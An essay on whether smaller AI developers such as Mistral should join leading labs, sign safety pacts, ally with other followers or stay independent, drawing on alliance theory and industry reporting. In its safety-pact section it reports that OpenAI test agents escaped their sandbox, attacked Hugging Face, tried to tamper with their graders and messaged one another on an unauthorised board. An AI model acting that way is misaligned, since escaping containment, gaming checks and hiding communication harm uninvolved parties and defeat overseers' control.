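# Whether smaller AI developers should take sides: alliances, safety pacts and neutrality in a race between stronger rivals

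## Smaller developers and the choices before them

Dozens of companies train general-purpose AI models, which write text, program computers and answer questions on almost any subject. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading developers, with models at or near the best available. The others have weaker models, and most have far less money and far fewer chips.

A follower is unlikely to win the race, but it can ally with one of the leaders, sign a safety agreement with them (such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026), band together with other followers, or carry on alone. Small states between great powers have faced much the same decision for centuries, and the terms political scientists use to describe it apply fairly well to companies. But a state that chooses badly may lose its territory, while a company is more likely to lose its customers or its supply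 of chips.

### Small and behind

A smaller developer trains its own general-purpose models with far less money and compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models) than the leaders have. A lagging developer, whatever its size, has models that measurably trail the leaders'. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is both smaller and lagging.

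Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called SpaceXAI) lag behind the leaders, though neither is small. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and gives each a composite score, released a new version of its index on 27 October. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with a top score of 58, and Google came next with 50. Meta and xAI were therefore at least eight points behind the top score, although Meta's Muse Wonder Full led on one of the index's nine tests.

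A developer with enough money can recover quickly after falling behind. Google's 50 belonged to Gemini 4 Argon. By the end of October another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the index, with a score of 60 according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*. Mistral cannot count on gaining ten points within days.

Small companies can also lead in a narrow field. Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, built their businesses by competing with much larger companies in one specialty. Neither is known mainly for general-purpose models, so a pact on the most capable of these would probably affect them little.

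General-purpose models have their niches too. In the comparison accompanying Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*, Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, scored 15.8% on a benchmark of legal work, against 5.4% for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports a wider gap on a cybersecurity test, with 82% for Mistral Large 4, 0% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but notes that the two American models declined some of the tasks. Their low scores probably reflect what OpenAI and Anthropic let their models do, and are weak evidence of which company could build the better hacking tool.

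A follower can hope for more if it has a real niche, which gives it something to bargain with, or enough money to give it time. Mistral has some bargaining power but not much time.

### The size of the gap

The clearest way to compare a smaller developer with a leader is to use the same version of the same index for both. Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and described it as competitive with the strongest open-source models in the world. Most of Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. On version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, the preview scored about 14 points below GPT-6 Astra, and Tom's Hardware counted at least five Chinese open models above it, with scores from 39 to 46. The scores and list prices below come from Journal du Net. A token is a word or part of a word.

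| Model | Developer | Index score, v4.3.2 | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 52.7 | $50.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 44.8 | $4.40 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | 38.4 | $4.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 38.1 | $0.50 |

In the bottom row, OpenAI's cheap model roughly matches Mistral's best at about an eighth of the price per token. So a follower that gives up on the top of the market still faces competition from leaders at the lower end.

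The apparent size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, dated 27 October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and 60% of the total comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on it and GLM-5.3 scored 32, a gap of 25 points, compared with 8 on the older version. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tests, or the new tests may measure skills at which the leaders are stronger, since most open-weight models scored under 10% on a new set of scientific research tasks. Either way, the 14-point gap between Mistral Large 4 and GPT-6 Astra on the old version is more likely to understate the distance than to exaggerate it.

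The leaders have also continued to improve their models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it a score of 65 on version 5.0.1, a light revision of the same index. Two weeks earlier, the best open-weight models scored 32, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

The gap in money is wider still. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round that any European technology company has completed. Anthropic plans to sell about $100 billion of shares in a stock-market listing and hopes for a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, according to Heute. At current exchange rates, the sale would be nearly thirty times the size of Mistral's round, and the highest valuation Anthropic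 hopes for is about sixty times Mistral's. Anthropic's figures are targets that the listing may not reach.

Mistral's figures for its computing capacity are hard to reconcile. It trained the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on only 3,800 Nvidia processors, surprisingly few according to Journal du Net. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. But in The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expects the capacity it owns to roughly double over five years. If both figures are right, Mistral would have to rent at least two thirds of next year's capacity. One of them may also be misreported. *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (The Straits Times, 2026; the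 headline is in Singapore dollars) notes that the company has borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. That seems like a lot to spend if the capacity it owns will only double.

### Four choices, and mixtures of them

A follower looking at these numbers has four broad courses open to it:

- Join a leader. The follower sells itself to a leading developer, becomes its partner, or builds on the leader's model in place of its own. It gets better technology and gives up some or all of its freedom.
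- Sign a joint safety pact, that is, an agreement among developers on safety practices, disclosure or speed. Such a pact can be voluntary or binding.
- Ally with other followers, by pooling chips, data, research or political influence.
- Stay independent, training its own models and accepting no commitment that lets another developer decide what it builds.

Before making any of these choices, a smaller developer has to decide whether to train general-purpose models at all. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the head of Legora, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, argue that the gains come from using the most advanced AI, not from building it. According to Constantin, Mensch replies that whoever owns a closed model sets its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay on sale. A developer that accepts von der Leyen's argument and stops training has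 in effect made the first of these choices by joining a leader as a customer.

Real companies mix the four. A developer can sign a safety pact, rent its chips from another signatory and still compete with that signatory for business. Its commitments then conflict, because it will hesitate to accuse the company it rents chips from of breaking the pact.

Mistral is also a mixture. It trains its own models and sells customers independence from American suppliers, but Nvidia owns shares in it and makes its chips. Mistral can also run some Chinese models on its own infrastructure. Mensch told The Paypers that this creates no significant dependency, since the data stay within Mistral's systems. He was more concerned about relying on Chinese models for long, because their makers might stop upgrading them and China might restrict their export. Keeping the data in-house doesn't secure future access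 to the models.

### The vocabulary of alliances

In international relations, bandwagoning means that a weaker party sides with the strongest one. Romania did this in November 1940, when it joined Germany's Tripartite Pact a few months after the fall of France, its old protector. Character.AI, a chatbot company that trained its own models, did something comparable in 2024, when it licensed its technology to Google and its two founders went to work there. The usual objection is that bandwagoning makes the strongest party stronger and leaves the weaker one hoping for good treatment.

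Balancing is the opposite choice, in which weaker parties combine against the strongest. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria balanced against Napoleon in 1813. Audi, BMW and Daimler, otherwise rivals, bought the mapping company HERE together in 2015 to avoid depending on Google for maps. A party can also balance alone by building up its own strength. Theorists call this internal balancing, and the term describes Mistral's fundraising better than "neutral" does.

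Neutrality means taking no side in a particular contest and accepting duties towards all sides. Switzerland was neutral in both world wars, and the British chip designer Arm for many years licensed its designs to phone makers that competed hard with one another. A neutral AI developer would have to treat the leaders alike, for instance by giving all of them the same warning when it finds a dangerous flaw, so merely ignoring them is not enough. Non-entanglement is a looser and more lasting policy of avoiding commitments that could draw one into other people's contests. The United States followed it towards Europe for most of the nineteenth century, and Mistral offers its customers a commercial version by promising that no single vendor will lock them in.

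Alliances carry two opposing risks. One is entrapment, which means being dragged into an ally's fight. France went to war in 1914 over a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia because its ally Russia had come in on Serbia's side. Something similar happened on a smaller scale to the coding-tool company Windsurf in June 2025, when Anthropic cut most of its direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

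Abandonment is being deserted in one's own fight, as France deserted Czechoslovakia in 1938 despite a treaty of alliance. The nearest recent case among AI companies came in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mensch cites the episode in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. The Straits Times reports that the American government had ordered Anthropic to disable its most advanced models for all foreign nationals on grounds of national security. Access later returned, but Mensch complained that nobody had asked the Europeans. This was abandonment only in a loose sense, since Anthropic had not promised to defend its customers and was acting under orders. That is little reassurance to a follower, because a company that ties itself to a leader is also exposed to the decisions of the leader's government.

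A closer alliance lowers the risk of desertion but raises the risk of entrapment. Theories of balancing assume that no authority stands above the parties, but a company can take a partner to court, a remedy that states mostly lack. The law also restricts agreements between rival companies, and a coalition of followers could break competition law as easily as a coalition of leaders.

### Where the advice divides

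People who accept all of the above still give followers opposite advice, and much of their disagreement is factual. A good part of it is about how pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, would affect the ranking of developers. If a pact slows every signatory in the same proportion, Anthropic stays in front, Mistral stays well behind, and a follower has reason to suspect that the leaders are protecting their position. If the pact sets a ceiling that only the leaders have reached, the followers can keep advancing and narrow the gap.

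In the second case, a follower could do as well by free-riding, which means staying outside the pact and benefiting from the others' restraint without exercising any. This works only if the pact survives without it. One company with a model at 38 probably cannot wreck the pact by staying out, but a large group of such companies might, and so might one rich laggard.

Smaller developers may also be unable to check what the leaders claim. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 alongside Mythos 5.2, a related model that has fewer safeguards and goes only to organisations that Anthropic approves. The company says both models matched or beat its recent ones on most measures of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group METR, tested the release beforehand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's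 new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This testing helps considerably, but a rival without approved access still cannot repeat the tests on Mythos and has to decide how far to trust the people who ran them. If it does not trust them, it will struggle to tell a leader's sincere warning that the technology is moving too fast from an attempt to hold competitors back.

The last dispute is over whether a company can be independent if it does not control the chips it uses. Mensch wants Mistral to own "significant assets" such as data centres. The chips inside would still come from Nvidia, but Nvidia also sells to Mistral's rivals and has no obvious reason to cut off one customer to benefit another. A competing developer that rented capacity to Mistral might have such a reason, as might a company that had invested in a competitor. If Mistral does need to rent most of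 the capacity it wants next year, its independence will depend on who owns that capacity and what the rental contracts allow the owners to do.

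## The case for joining a leading developer

In 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit, promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means largely autonomous AI that does most economically valuable work better than people do. OpenAI worried that developers close to AGI would race too hard to take proper precautions. It left the details of the promise to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

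Few companies would put this in writing, but the reasoning is open to any follower that cares how the race ends. It goes roughly like this:

1. The follower is unlikely to build the most capable AI first.
2. A race with fewer runners is safer, because each has less reason to cut corners.
3. Helping a careful leader widens its lead, and a developer with a bigger lead can afford to be more cautious.

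The follower should therefore stop competing and put its people, chips and money behind the most careful leader.

### Does the argument fit a small developer?

Mistral is very unlikely to overtake OpenAI from 14 or more points behind, and the gap may well grow. METR recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. A smaller developer can't get the same help simply by paying for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using them to build competing AI systems, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes. Richer developers that have fallen behind, such as Meta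 or xAI, have better odds, judging by how quickly Google recovered in October.

Rivalry probably does speed up development. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (Reuters, in The Star, 2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the contest between the two companies. But a leader mostly watches the rivals right behind it. Anthropic could relax a good deal if OpenAI stopped training models, but if Mistral stopped, Anthropic would probably change nothing, because it would still have to worry about OpenAI and Google.

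Some recent evidence suggests that leading developers use their leads to take precautions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of it. With a four-month lead, Anthropic could wait about two weeks longer and still use up the same share.

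It is unclear whether a follower could add a month. Mistral's €3 billion is about 4% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public on 19 November, so its money would make little difference. Its researchers might help more, especially if the leader is short of people who work on security or alignment. The case for joining is much stronger for a developer near the front, because its exit would ease the competitive pressure and its chips and staff would add substantially to the leader's, but such a developer also has the best reason to think it can still win.

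### OpenAI's promise eight years on

In March 2026 critics argued that OpenAI had met the condition in its own charter for stepping aside, and should do so. They are right only if AGI will probably arrive within two years and a careful rival is closer to it than OpenAI. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which was decent evidence that a rival was ahead. But a composite test score is a poor guide to who will reach AGI first, especially when the leaders are only months apart.

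The timing is even harder to judge, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI may already be here. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as saying, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he is right, OpenAI got there first and the promise no longer applies. The article doubts his claim and points out that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the nearest thing it has to a test of the charter's definition. The critics' case is therefore plausible but hard to prove, because OpenAI wrote only that the typical trigger "might be" better-than-even odds and named nobody to judge them.

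The clause was still in the copy of the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as one of the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt the charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that an attorney in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions" the states had won. But the statement adds that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

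OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now seems to intend something weaker. In *Our principles* (2026), he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further, but he does not mention giving up the race. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. OpenAI had not withdrawn the charter, so this overstates the change in its commitments, but it is probably a good prediction. Saunders, drawing on his three years as a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Principles for the AGI race* that the charter's clause seemed "mostly to be unrealistic".

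The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, are best placed to enforce it. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign page. They would have to tell a company that they also run, and that is considering a stock-market listing, to stop competing.

### Joining out of self-interest

A follower can also join a leader without caring about safety. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) found that states usually ally against whoever threatens them, but that very weak states are more likely than others to side with the strong. A weak state adds little to a coalition against a powerful neighbour, and the neighbour can punish it for joining. Weak states are also more likely to give in when they have no useful allies.

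Mistral fits this description fairly well. Its best model would add little to a group of followers, since OpenAI's cheap model already roughly matches it.

Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that many states join the stronger side to gain something, even when they are not afraid of it. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten and Mussolini hoped for a share of the gains. When a company joins a stronger one, its owners are often paid in the stronger company's shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, paid the whole $60 billion price in its own stock when it bought the coding-tool company Cursor in August 2026, according to AI Central. Cursor's owners exchanged a company with about $4 billion in annualised revenue for roughly 3% of a far larger one.

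Schweller's account probably fits technology companies better, because their investors can profit from a sale even if the product disappears. But it also weakens the safety argument, since a company that joins for profit will go to whoever pays most. That bidder may not be the most careful developer or even, as with SpaceX, one of the three leaders.

### Ways of joining, and ways out

A merger is the most complete way to join and the hardest to undo. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it reportedly asked Amodei to take over as chief executive and merge the two companies. Amodei declined. Anthropic was the follower then, and the terms were unusually good because its own chief would have run the combined company, but it would still have given up its separate models and staff. A merger based on the belief that OpenAI had already won would have closed a company that,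 three years later, is ahead of OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index.

Altman returned to the idea of a merger in October 2026, when he described to employees three ways the race might end, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported. One of them, the "Demis plan", is named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and would merge the main developers into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that dozens of countries share. With no competition between laboratories, none would have a reason to release ever more powerful systems without enough safety controls, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes the plan as a single international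 consortium that would supply models to the participating nations. A smaller developer might find that easier to accept than joining a private company, though it would still lose its independence.

A smaller developer that is bought may keep its name, but the buyer takes over its decisions. Cursor's engineers can now use SpaceX's Colossus computing cluster, and they build products under xAI's Grok brand. In response to the sale, OpenAI moved to end Cursor's access to its models. Nvidia's 2026 purchase of Hugging Face was different, because Nvidia is a chip supplier and Hugging Face is mainly a site for sharing other people's open models. Hugging Face gave up its independence from a company that sells chips to many of its users. Founders can't reverse a sale like this unless the new owner agrees to sell the company or spin it off.

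It seems right for a follower to think of hiring and licensing deals as mergers, even though they look easier to reverse. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and paid for a licence to its models. Amazon made a similar deal that June with Adept, which was building AI agents, and Google followed in August with Character.AI. All three smaller companies survived and could in theory have trained another large model, but the founders and many of the researchers who knew how to do this had left. Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and Character.AI came to rely on other people's models. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, although it let the deal through.

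An exclusive partnership is the easiest to leave, but leaving can take years. OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its technology and agreed to sell largely through Microsoft's Azure cloud in return for money and computing power. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a leaked memo that the partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft’s exclusivity today, but last week’s leaked memo leaves questions*. Microsoft reportedly considered legal action in March 2026 over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon.

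OpenAI and Microsoft agreed new terms in April. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider, but Microsoft remains a major shareholder, keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and receives a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports. The licence now applies regardless of how far the technology advances. Microsoft's rights had previously excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. Not For Private Gain lists this freedom among the things lost in the 2025 restructuring. So even a partnership can take away some of a developer's freedom to be cautious. OpenAI was able to loosen the arrangement partly because Amazon had offered it an alternative. A smaller developer would also need an alternative partner, and probably wouldn't find one with $50 billion to offer.

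### Trusting the leader

The safety argument depends on the follower being able to tell which leader is careful, and no neutral party certifies this. Saunders thinks some laboratories would be more responsible than others with a dangerous technology, but he is unsure how large the difference is and thinks it could change over time. If a follower merges with the most careful developer in 2026, that developer may have become careless by 2029.

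Outside checks are improving. METR has now looked inside Anthropic, and Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies have discussed a legally binding deal to test each other's models. But the deal would cover only models already on sale, and a direct competitor is hardly a neutral examiner. Tests of a model are also weak evidence of what its maker would do with a large lead.

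Even Anthropic's delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the training begin. It still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A follower can reasonably give more weight to the filing than to the essay.

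A promise to assist is also hard to enforce. If OpenAI declared that a rival had met the trigger and then did nothing, the rival probably couldn't make it help. A court might even be more likely to punish the promise than to enforce it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI down, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists restricting output and dividing up markets among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between laboratories can raise. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter laboratories from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded.

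A completed merger avoids the problem of broken promises because the follower has already provided its help, and competition authorities have an established procedure for reviewing mergers. However, the follower can't undo a merger the way it can break a promise. Partnerships and licences are more binding than a promise but easier to leave than a merger, so a follower with doubts has good reason to start with one of those.

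A smaller developer has much less to bargain with once it has joined a leading one. Saunders compares AI researchers with the physicists behind the atomic bomb. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein had influence when they wrote to President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. In 1945, Szilárd petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached Truman. Saunders had a milder version of this experience at OpenAI, where he proposed ideas to those in power, felt ignored and eventually resigned.

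Insiders sometimes win concessions. Saunders and several colleagues pressed OpenAI to promise not to release models at its higher risk levels unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that promise, although its chief executive kept the main say over whether a model was safe enough. A follower can also negotiate before it joins, while the leader still wants something from it. It could ask for board seats or the right to publish safety concerns. The reported offer to Amodei in 2023 suggests that the terms can be very good when the leader is desperate.

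The leader may also use the help to go faster. Anthropic put off a training run, but it had also roughly doubled its pace in a year. Altman reportedly favours an international inspectorate for AI, like the one for nuclear energy, but he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International. If one developer's lead grew large enough, the result might be another ending that Altman described in October and called "terrible", in which a single company builds AI that improves itself and then cuts its rivals off from chips.

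In Anthropic's defence, it has put some of its resources into safety. According to a reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post, it is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. It has also said that for two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. But, as Tech Trenches complains, Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work.

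A follower can't do much about that after handing over money or chips, which are just as useful for making models more capable. It would do better to offer help that is hard to divert, such as its own security specialists or computing time that the leader may use only for safety tests. Felstead lists shared computing for safety work among the ways separate laboratories could cooperate, so a follower could give this kind of help without joining anyone.

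## The case for a joint safety pact

A follower that signs a safety pact can work with the leaders on safety and still keep its own models, staff and chips. Most of the current pacts and proposals date from the autumn of 2026, and an accident at OpenAI that July was a major reason for them.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from their closed environment, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the software grading them. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. OpenAI then paused part of its training and slowed its other development work.

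### Why a follower might sign

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a far smaller company that had no part in the test. An accident at one developer can also frighten the public and bring new rules for the whole industry. American nuclear operators learned this in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. One company owned the plant, but every operator came under suspicion. Within nine months the operators had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and all of them joined.

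This is mainly a reason to get the leaders to sign, since the most dangerous models are mostly theirs. But followers can cause accidents too. Mistral Large 4 beat the leaders' models on a cybersecurity test partly because those models declined some of the tasks. A weaker model that helps a hacker may do more harm than a stronger one that refuses. And a company that has released a model's weights can't recall them when it finds a flaw.

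Signing may also give a follower a say in rules that it will have to obey later. Developers began to publish safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Two years later, California made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. A company that helps draft a voluntary standard can object to a test that only a company with thousands of staff could run, which is much harder to do once the standard has become law.

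Supporters also argue that a pact without the fastest followers won't last. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down together, developers outside the pact would start to catch up, and the leaders would have less and less reason to keep waiting. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

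Similar fears probably explain why an open letter failed in 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

This argument applies best to Meta, xAI and the stronger Chinese developers, any of which might close much of the gap during a long pause. Mistral probably couldn't, so its refusal would do less damage to the pact. Whether signing would benefit any of these developers is a separate question.

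### What signatories have promised

The only pact that includes all three leaders and many followers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first 16 signatories included Mistral, Cohere of Canada, Zhipu of China (now Z.ai), Naver of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both of Abu Dhabi. The American coding company Magic, Nvidia, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

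The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which describes what the framework should include. Each company must assess the risks of its models, including before release, and name the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it can't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it must not develop or release the model. But each company sets its own thresholds, so signatories can all keep the promise while accepting quite different risks.

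The promises also cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A follower can argue that none of its models qualify, and Mistral is far enough behind to argue this credibly. The definition makes the pact easy for a follower to sign, but it also means that the leaders gain little when one does.

Amodei proposed something more demanding on 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. Amodei's plan, as Holland & Knight summarises it, has three steps:

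1. Leading companies let independent evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, if a model can break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its maker has to pass set safety checks before going further. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.
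3. Governments extend the limits to the rest of the world, including non-democratic countries, with inspections to check that everyone complies.

The limits in the second step would affect followers to very different degrees. A checkpoint tied to a dangerous ability would not apply to a follower until its model had that ability. A cap on computing power would probably not affect Mistral, which trains its models on comparatively few chips. But a ban on using AI to improve AI could apply to a follower from the first day, and might remove one of its few ways of catching up cheaply.

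The second step also leaves out China, where developers such as Z.ai make models that outscore Mistral's. The fastest followers would therefore stay outside until the third step, which Amodei considers the hardest. This order seems to me a serious weakness, though it is hard to see how he could have put China first.

The voluntary White House Accord followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Meta and xAI trail the leaders, but no smaller developer signed, so the auditors' early practices will probably suit companies with far bigger budgets than Mistral's.

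Smaller developers had a much larger part in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The official text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, though press reports mostly counted six countries and ten companies. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. The Call is open to new signatories, which may explain some of the differences.

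Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Call. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Developers that signed the Call promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them wide discretion. Together with governments and researchers, they promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and a public repository for non-sensitive test results. A small developer could use the repository to avoid paying for tests that someone else has already designed.

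One clause covers the removal of safeguards from models, which is easiest when the weights are public. The signatories acknowledged the danger but said they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral and Hugging Face would have wanted this wording because both depend on open models. Nobody has published a record of who proposed it, and the French hosts may have wanted it too. Still, it is decent evidence that followers can influence a text when enough of them take part.

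### Who kept the Seoul promise

Signatories had until February 2025 to publish a framework. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Meta had released a framework by then and xAI a draft, but Mistral had published nothing. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories.

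| Signatories | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Other large companies | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | IBM, Samsung |
| Smaller developers | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

All three leaders had published a full framework, compared with four of the ten smaller developers. IBM and Samsung had each released only a related document. Inflection has a partial excuse for not publishing a framework, since it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

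The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest check, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a questionnaire to assess nine companies, seven of them Seoul signatories. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai still had not. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but some of the findings on whether companies carry out their frameworks deserve less trust because they come from the companies' own answers.

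Cost is a poor explanation for why Mistral has not published a framework. Cohere managed to publish one, and METR offers a free draft written for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. Mistral's leaders may see little need for a framework, since the institute found that they consistently play down the most severe risks. The institute's reviewers gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies. Alternatively, Mistral may have a private framework, since it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which makers of the riskiest models give their frameworks to regulators. A private framework would still not fulfil the Seoul promise, which was to publish one.

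The leading developers have a better record of publishing safety frameworks than of making strong commitments and keeping them. *AI Safety Index* reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks and calculated that a company that copied the best practice of every peer would get 54%. The median score was about 18%, so a smaller developer that published a mediocre framework would be typical.

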